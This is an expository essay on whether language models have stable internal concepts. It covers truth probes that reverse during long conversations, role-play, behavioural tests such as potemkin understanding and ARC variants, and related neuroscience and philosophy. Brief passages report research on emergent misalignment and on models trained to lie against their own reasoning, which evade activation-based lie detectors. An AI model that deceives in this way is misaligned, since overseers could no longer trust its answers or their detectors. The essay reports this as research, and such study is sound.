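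In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics, worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists in that model. But steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth improved them. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

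### When answers change sides during a conversation

All these tests compare separate sets of statements. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the same questions through a single conversation. It mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

The researchers began with yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". General questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer whatever the conversation is about. Other questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), concerned the topic of a particular conversation. The researchers presented each question with both answers and recorded the model's hidden activity as it processed the word "yes" or "no". They then trained a linear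 probe on the general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin for a set of questions is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here is an invented example with two questions, counting "no" as the factual answer to both.

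| Question | Start: "no" | Start: "yes" | Difference | End: "no" | End: "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Can you feel pain? | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | | 5 | | | −3 |

The margin falls from 5 to −3, although the answers to the second question are still in the right order. A negative margin therefore shows that a set has reversed overall, but some questions in it may not have. Raising the scores of both answers equally would not change the margin.

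### The opposite-day control

The researchers told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the non-factual answers to general questions had moved to the "factual" side. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

The first probe may therefore have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labeling the answers by the facts. They used this kind of probe in the rest of their main experiments.

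They then gave the model two existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions about that conversation's topic had become negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same.

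The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

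The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it, so the reversal did not depend on using another model's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn.

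Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had somewhat more.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model by pushing its activity just before the answer in one direction. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. The effect was more consistent on the consciousness questions. These experiments used activity from an earlier point than the probes did, so they don't show whether the model uses the factuality direction itself.

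The study covered only a few conversations. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model's representation of truth changed, so that by the end of the chakra conversation it represented false claims about chakras as true. The scores changed quickly, which counts against this explanation. In the scripted argument, they followed whichever side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the scores much of the way back, though the margin did not become positive again.

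Lampinen and colleagues think the direction may reflect what the model's current role would assert. This would explain why the scores followed the speaker in the argument, and why a story, which doesn't cast the model as a believer, had less effect. Opposite day doesn't rule this out, because a model playing that game is still an assistant that reverses its answers on request, while the role in the chakra conversation includes asserting the false claims.

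Another possibility, which overlaps with the explanation about roles, is that the probe never measured truth. With no earlier conversation, the model plays an assistant that normally gives true answers, so "true" and "what the assistant would assert" apply to nearly the same answers. The opposite-day examples separate truth from the requested answer, but not from everything else that usually accompanies truth.

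*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) shows that a model can play a character without representing the character's false beliefs as true. The study prompted models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested false claims the character would have accepted, such as the claim that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". The models played the roles convincingly, but their representations of these claims stayed close to those of other falsehoods along the truth direction. A separate direction, almost perpendicular to the truth direction, distinguished claims the character would accept from claims he would reject.

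So truth directions don't always follow the role. The results may differ because the studies used different models, probes or conversations. In the chakra conversation, for example, the model's side already contained many of the false claims, while a prompt only describes a character. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the results.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models in three ways and compared the probe's results with the models' behavior. Persona training used answers written in character. Character training also taught the model a description of the character's worldview and had it describe itself in character. The third method used harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

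The researchers scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1. They checked whether each model would defend a false claim when challenged and whether it would rely on the claim in later reasoning. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. The claims were a character's beliefs in the first two rows and mostly harmful falsehoods in the third.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning | Cosine between old and new truth directions |
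|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% | 0.82 |
| Character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.58 |

The same tests could help explain the reversals in conversation. If the model's representation of truth had changed, the model should defend the claims about chakras, reason from them, and still represent them as true when someone else makes them. If the model only represents what its role would assert, the reversal should disappear when the claim is in an encyclopedia entry or the model steps out of the role. Researchers could test whether the probe measures truth at all by using common misconceptions, where the popular answer differs from the true one, with no earlier conversation.

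Lie detectors can also be tested on models whose hidden beliefs are known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to give answers that contradicted the conclusions of their written reasoning. Detectors that relied on the models' internal activity did much worse on these models than on models only prompted to lie. Such detectors may partly track the circumstances of a lie rather than the model's beliefs.

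For now, the explanation about roles fits the conversation experiments best, mainly because the scores changed with the speaker in the argument. If it is right, the probe's direction did not represent truth alone.

### Drifting codes in the brain

During the chakra conversation, the model's answers changed along with its representations. In animals, representations can change while behavior stays the same.

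Driscoll and colleagues (2017) studied mice that had learned to navigate a T-shaped maze in virtual reality and performed almost perfectly. They recorded individual cells in the posterior parietal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation and decisions, over many days. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, the cells gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to most. A decoder trained on one day's recordings therefore did worse on recordings from more distant days. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes the code as mostly stable within a day but reorganized over weeks.

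Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and they have since found it in areas involved in vision, smell and memory. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift in Mouse Hippocampal Dorsal CA1 Region* notes that some cells in the hippocampus keep responding to the same place for a long time, while others gain, lose or move their preferred places. Some apparent drift may come from changes in how an animal samples its surroundings, even if the surroundings stay the same.

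Nobody knows what drift is for, if anything. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists several proposals: it could be a flaw the brain has to correct, a way to keep learning, or a way to mark when something happened.

### Does a stable meaning need a stable code?

Drift seems to show that a brain can keep track of a place without using the same cells each time. The brain could do this in several ways.

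The simplest way for neural activity to keep its meaning as it drifts is to change only in ways that don't affect the rest of the brain. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes this as drift in a "null coding space". Suppose a later brain area adds up the activity of two cells and signals "left" if the total is above 3. If one cell's activity rises by as much as the other's falls, the total stays the same and so does the signal.

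| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first day | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right, first day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, three weeks later | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Right, three weeks later | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total across the cells is the same on both days, even though no single cell is stable, so the later area doesn't have to change. Someone who recorded only the first cell would wrongly conclude that the code for "left" had disappeared.

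If the total also drifts, the decoder can adjust to compensate. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that this is easier when a few cells change abruptly than when all of them change slightly. If nine cells still indicate "left" and one suddenly indicates "right", the decoder can treat that cell as changed and adjust its weight. Recordings from parietal and visual cortex did not fit a model in which every cell drifts by small random steps.

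States can also change while the relations between them stay fixed. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, earlier recordings from individual brain areas were consistent with rotations and reflections of the whole code. Two places that had similar codes on the first day would therefore still have similar codes weeks later, as with the harmless changes of code described earlier.

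Distances between states don't alone determine what each state means. If the codes for the two arms of a T-shaped maze are mirror images, swapping "left" and "right" leaves every distance the same. The decoder also needs to know what a few of the states represent. In a two-dimensional code that rotates around its center, knowing where two states have moved is enough to locate the rest, as long as those two aren't on the same line through the center. So a representation may keep its meaning if the relations between its states stay stable and a few of the states are known.

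### Drift under further training

Artificial networks also change under further training. The cosines in Sturgeon and colleagues' table show that the amount of change depends on the training. Another of their comparisons gave a cosine of about 0.97 for persona training.

An old probe can still work when its cosine with a new probe is low. Hidden activity varies mostly along a few directions, and two probes can agree on those while differing in thousands of others. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on new kinds of statement, while cosines that gave more weight to the directions where activity varied most explained 98%.

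A probe can still work well after the model it was built for is fine-tuned. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a truth direction that researchers found in the language model Qwen3-32B and then used unchanged as a probe on 15 fine-tuned versions. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of false statements were classified as true, the probe recognized half of the true ones in a typical version.

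Other training can change how concepts relate to each other. Ying and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before and 0.62 after. A rotation of the whole representation would not have caused this drop, because a newly trained probe would have performed equally well.

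A probe may stop working only because the code has changed, as with the rotated version of network A in the first section. That can't fully explain the chakra conversation. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and its answers would not have changed if a decoder had kept up with a change of code.

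## Can broader tests of behaviour detect a missing concept?

Tests that require a model to use one concept in several ways often expose failures that an ordinary test misses. Some of these failures look like the slips people make with concepts they understand, but others are too systematic to be slips. A model that passed every such test still might not have a single internal representation of the concept.

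Unlike probes, these tests need no access to a model's hidden activity and no assumption about how it stores a concept.

### Why exams work for people

When a student correctly answers a few good questions about a concept, a teacher usually concludes that the student could handle many other cases. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

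To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that gives each possible example $x$ a 1 if it fits the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ that only people with the correct interpretation can answer correctly:

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

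Suppose people understand "haiku" in only the three ways listed in the first three rows below. The table shows which three-line poems each interpretation accepts.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 syllables | 5-8-5 syllables | 4-4-4 syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| "Lines of 5, 8 and 5" | no | yes | no |
| "Any three lines" | yes | yes | yes |
| One that no person has | yes | no | yes |

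For people, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation rejects it. A model with the interpretation in the last row also rejects it, but accepts the 4-4-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Each question such a model gets wrong is a potemkin. An exam written for people is therefore a sound test of a language model only if every way the model can misunderstand a concept is also a way people misunderstand it.

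### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone for each. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

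For concepts that the models had defined correctly, the average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is double the error rate, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The researchers doubled it to make 1 mean "no better than guessing", because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

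*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The study also didn't test people on its tasks, though the post predicts that they would have done better than the models.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the first objection by adding correctly classified examples to the keystone. They found that models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions.

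Some of the failures may be weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. The models classified worst in psychology, where the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a particular bias, such as "naive cynicism", and a careful reader could disagree with the majority. In game theory, computer programs checked the generated examples, but the constraints were hard to meet. For one concept, a model had to invent a game in which, at equilibrium, one player chooses the first action with an exact probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but misclassified only 18% of the examples, so it may have had more trouble with the constraints than with the concepts.

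Another of their tests needs no outside labels. A model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But consistent answers can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1's answers about the psychological biases never conflicted, yet its judgements differed from the psychologists' on 41% of the posts.

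### One rule, five uses

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested models from early 2026 on rules that the models had to work out themselves. The rules come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a 3-by-3 grid has one gray cell, whose position determines the color of the whole row in the answer.

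Besides coloring another grid, someone who has grasped this rule could write a program that applies it, judge whether other pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, or work backwards from a colored grid to one that could have produced it. Beger and colleagues tested models on these five tasks, using 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones they made by hand. A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five.

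| Model | Public puzzles: ordinary task | All five uses | All five, if independent | New puzzles: ordinary task | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

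The scores drop partly because passing all five tests is harder than passing any one of them. A model that passes each test 80% of the time will pass all five 33% of the time if its failures are independent, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The fourth column shows this baseline for each model, calculated by multiplying its five scores. Every model did better than its baseline, because a puzzle that is hard in one test tends to be hard in the others.

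At the opposite extreme, a model would either grasp a rule and pass every test or miss it and fail them all, so its combined score would equal its score on each test. GPT-5.4's lowest score on any one test was 73.6%, for writing programs, so it could not have passed all five more often than that. Its actual combined score of 46.6% is about a third of the way from the baseline of 34.0% to this ceiling. On the same measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro is about halfway and Claude Opus 4.6 is about a fifth of the way. Success with one use of a rule is therefore a fairly weak guide to success with the others.

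The combined score is also strict. To pass the classification test, a model had to judge five pairs correctly. GPT-5.4 got about 96% of the individual judgments right, but got all five right in only 83.8% of cases. A program had to work on hundreds of grids, while working backwards required only one correct answer.

The scores on the new puzzles are low partly because the puzzles are hard. Most of the models failed the ordinary task more than half the time. The models had probably also seen public ARC puzzles in training, which would have raised their scores on those puzzles.

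### Contradicting a correct program

Beger and colleagues compared each model's other answers with the program it had written for the rule, using only cases in which the program solved the puzzle's own examples. On the public puzzles, in three of the other tests, the program matched 99.1% of the model's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones.

This rules out the explanation that the model was consistently applying a slightly different rule. Otherwise, the second figure is less striking than it looks. We should expect low agreement, because a program that is right about every grid can't agree with a wrong answer about one. A more informative measure is how often a model gave a wrong answer despite having written a correct program. For GPT-5.4, this happened in about 3% of judgments about pairs, 13% of attempts to work backwards and 18% of attempts to invent a pair.

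Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had no access to its program and had to find the rule again. Some of the contradictions may have occurred because the model failed to find the rule a second time, rather than because it failed to apply a rule it had found.

Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the examples in a puzzle can fit more than one rule. Another collection of programs generalizes the puzzle with the gray cells to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This extension is reasonable, but nothing in the original puzzle requires it. A model that rejects a pair may therefore be following a different rule that fits the examples as well as the intended one.

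### A street map with impossible streets

The usual test may hardly depend on the concept. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

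Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. They represented the streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections. Some transformers were trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. All of them predicted legal turns almost perfectly, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

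Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformers had a coherent map by comparing the continuations they allowed after different routes to the same corner, with the same destination. A driver can continue in the same ways after either route, so a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each turn in it a probability above 1%.

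| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Same continuations after both routes | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced a tenth of the model's turns with other legal turns and checked whether it could still reach the destination. A driver with a map would find another route after such a change, but replacing even 1% of turns reduced the share of valid trips from 99% to 69% for the transformer trained on shortest routes.

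The probe could usually read the current intersection from all three transformers, so a readable location doesn't guarantee a usable map. But the continuation test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one continuation differs. The transformer trained on random walks failed it half the time, yet its map was good enough to complete 97% of trips when detours replaced half of its turns.

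Vafa and colleagues also drew a map to fit the routes this transformer produced. Their method used real streets where possible and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

Occasional random mistakes in following a correct map don't explain the transformer's errors. To test this explanation, the researchers took routes from the true map and added random errors at the transformer's own error rate. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one drawn from the transformer's routes.

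### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Another way to broaden a test is to teach a model something new and see how it generalizes. In the four-animal example, networks that gave identical outputs learned different things from the same lesson about a canary. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them.

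Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which gives the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The transformer learned to predict positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1). The researchers then trained it further to predict forces, using a few correct examples. This should have been easy if it already represented the quantities that Newton's law depends on.

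Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different one to each of five sets of predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't even depend on distance. For comparison, a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses, and copied the forces from similar cases, led to Newton's law all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information. The strange formulas probably aren't laws that the transformer had learned. They show that its predictions didn't follow any simple law.

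The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, so the task might seem unfair. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from every system on which they tested the transformer. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and its predictions led to another wrong formula.

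A smaller experiment, covering only five solar systems, tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the ten values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed to recognize that it applied.

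### Kepler inside the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the original failure to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so nothing in the input showed which intervals were close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the vectors the transformer had learned for these symbols, they got an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Such an imprecise representation of position would make it hard for the network to compute distances, and therefore forces.

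They trained new transformers on simpler data with ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then varied how many of these positions each transformer could use. When a transformer could use only the last two, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999) but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it could use 100, the probe read the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The 100-position transformer also predicted orbits more accurately.

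A general-purpose network can therefore form a representation of force, but the network that favored ellipses predicted better. Testers looking for Newton's law might conclude that this second network lacked the right concept. It does lack the concept they had in mind, but ellipses also describe the orbits correctly.

Liu and colleagues suspect that only the network with forces would work in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. They also didn't intervene on either network to check whether it uses what the probes could read. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so force depended only on position. Both networks had the information needed to compute the force, and the probes measured how easily it could be read.

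### Slips or missing concepts?

Models that fail these broader tests may still have the concepts but apply them badly, just as people who know how to multiply sometimes get a multiplication wrong. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is how well they apply it on a particular occasion.

If so, failures should come and go between attempts and become rarer with more time to think, whereas a missing concept should produce failures that persist and follow a pattern.

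Many of the failures in PotARCin look like slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it passed only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings because the tests required so many queries. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37.6% of the public puzzles with thinking and 21.8% without it, so higher settings might raise the scores in the table.

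They also compared breadth with repetition on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed every type of test. Running five different tests once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single test five times did so in 20.2%. Most of the difference came from the test in which the model had to invent a pair. Without it, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On rules that GPT-5.4 could handle, most failures therefore seem to come from unreliability rather than from an inability to use the rule in a particular way. This may not hold for the harder puzzles that it never passed.

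The street-map experiment, however, suggests that the errors weren't simply random, because random errors at the same rate did much less damage to the map. The transformers trained on shortest routes also failed consistently when detours introduced a few legal but unexpected turns, which random errors wouldn't explain.

A comparison with people would help, but there is little evidence to base it on. Mancoridis and colleagues describe potemkins as combinations of answers that no human would give, and support this with selected examples rather than an experiment. For the new ARC puzzles, team members checked that someone other than the puzzle's author could solve the ordinary task, but they didn't measure how well people do on the five uses. People do make mistakes on the ordinary task. An earlier study had collected wrong human answers to 374 of the 400 public puzzles, and Beger and colleagues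 used these as faulty examples.

Researchers also gave the HANS test of sentence pairs to people, whose errors, unlike BERT's, didn't cluster where a shortcut failed. Researchers could make the same comparison for potemkins by asking people to define a concept and then use it.

### What no test of behavior can settle

Failures can be good evidence that a concept is missing, once we have ruled out slips, unclear labels and unfair tasks. Success is harder to interpret, because a keystone works only if we know which misunderstandings are possible, and nobody has a complete list for language models. Each new test rules out some misunderstandings, but a model could have others and still pass every test so far.

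Even unlimited tests of behaviour would not show whether a model has a stable internal representation. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the street map entirely in terms of behaviour. A model has recovered the map if, after every possible route, it allows exactly the continuations that the streets allow. They prove that a model meets this definition if and only if it always identifies exactly which next turns are legal. But a table listing the legal turns after every route would also meet it, even though two routes to the same corner would have separate entries with nothing linking them.

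Tests of learning can also fail to detect a missing concept. Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine could store a reply for every possible conversation history, including those in which someone teaches it a new word. It would respond to each lesson just as a person might, without generalizing.

We can dismiss such machines in practice because they would be far too large. With about two possible turns at each corner, there are around $10^{30}$ routes of 100 turns from any starting point, and the largest transformer in the street-map experiment had only 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. It must have used some kind of compression, but its size doesn't tell us which kind. Networks A, B and C from the four-animal example each had four hidden units and gave the same outputs for every input.

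## What would make an internal state be about something?

For an internal state to be about horses, something has to connect it to horses rather than to whatever usually appears alongside them. Philosophers disagree about what that connection is, and their accounts imply different answers even for a single unit that detects source tags on pictures of horses. They also disagree about whether a system needs a unified representation of something to understand it.

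### A machine that stores every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) explains how his conversation machine would work. Programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

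The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but we can't learn from them how well that person plays. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

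He doesn't conclude that all intelligent systems must work alike, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently. He suggests that intelligence needs a certain "richness", perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. So his argument counts against a lookup table, but not necessarily against a network that represents one concept in several separate ways.

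People who judge intelligence by behavior can reply that Block is just changing the meaning of "intelligence". The philosopher Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved like a speaker in every essential way would have as good a claim to know the language as a person, whatever its mechanisms. Block answers that performance can already mislead us about intelligence as we ordinarily understand it, as the chess example shows.

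Another objection is that the machine is physically impossible. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That makes

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations. Even six sentences would give $10^{90}$, which is more than the roughly $10^{80}$ particles in the observable universe. Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). The limit is a few seconds, according to his post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

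Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold even in imaginary cases. Changing the definition to exclude systems whose storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation would add a condition on internal processing, which is what Block was arguing for.

### Following rules without understanding

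John Searle's Chinese room argument is more sweeping. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program, however it works, is sufficient for understanding. His example was a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. A reader can tell, without being told, that he didn't eat it, and the program could draw similar conclusions.

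Searle imagines doing the program's work himself in Chinese, which he can't read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese symbols and a set of English rules for matching them. He follows the rules and returns answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't know that the symbols are about restaurants, or that some of them are questions.

We can do the same with network A from the first section. Suppose we ask someone to work out $5x + y - 14.5$ with $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, then write one symbol if the result is positive and another if it isn't. They get 4.5 and write the correct symbol without knowing that the numbers came from a picture of three fingers. The exercise also works with network B, which has no shared direction for "three". If Searle is right, unifying a network's representations does not by itself bring it closer to understanding.

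Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do every step in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer isn't decisive, because people are unaware of most of what their own brains do. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) also denies that the system must lack understanding just because the person does. It treats the argument as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

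Others suggest putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that some of his symbols would then come from the camera, but he would have no way of knowing it. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, but he claims that running a program isn't enough.

### Connecting symbols to the world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. He imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as scholars decipher ancient scripts, but Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language.

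Harnad's proposed solution starts with perception. A learned detector picks out the features that distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them, such as mules and donkeys, and the symbol "horse" names the category it detects. New symbols can then be formed by combining old ones, so someone who already has "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description. He considered neural networks a natural way to learn the detectors.

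An image classifier comes close to this design, but its connection to pictures doesn't guarantee that its "horse" unit is about horses. If only the horse pictures in a collection have a source tag, a unit that detects the tag can separate horses from everything else in that collection. Harnad's detectors are supposed to distinguish horses from anything that might be confused with them, and a finite set of pictures can't show whether a detector does that.

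### Reshuffling what words refer to

Even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what their words refer to. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows why, and two objects are enough to illustrate it. Suppose Alba is a horse, Bruno is a dog, and Alba is bigger than Bruno. We can swap the two objects throughout the interpretation, for both names and predicates, and the same sentences will still be true.

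| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Alba" | Alba | Bruno |
| "Bruno" | Bruno | Alba |
| "is a horse" | true of Alba | true of Bruno |
| "is a dog" | true of Bruno | true of Alba |
| "is bigger than" | holds from Alba to Bruno | holds from Bruno to Alba |

"Alba is a horse" is still true, because "Alba" now refers to Bruno and "is a horse" is now true of Bruno. "Bruno is a horse" is still false, and "Alba is bigger than Bruno" is still true. In general, let $\pi$ be any one-to-one reshuffling of the objects. If a name refers to $a$ and a predicate is true of the objects in a set $S$, the new interpretation uses $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(S)$ instead. Since

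$$a \in S \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \pi(a) \in \pi(S),$$

every sentence that applies a predicate to a name keeps its truth value. The same goes for relations and for sentences with "some" or "all". A network trained only on true sentences about Alba and Bruno would therefore receive exactly the same data under both interpretations.

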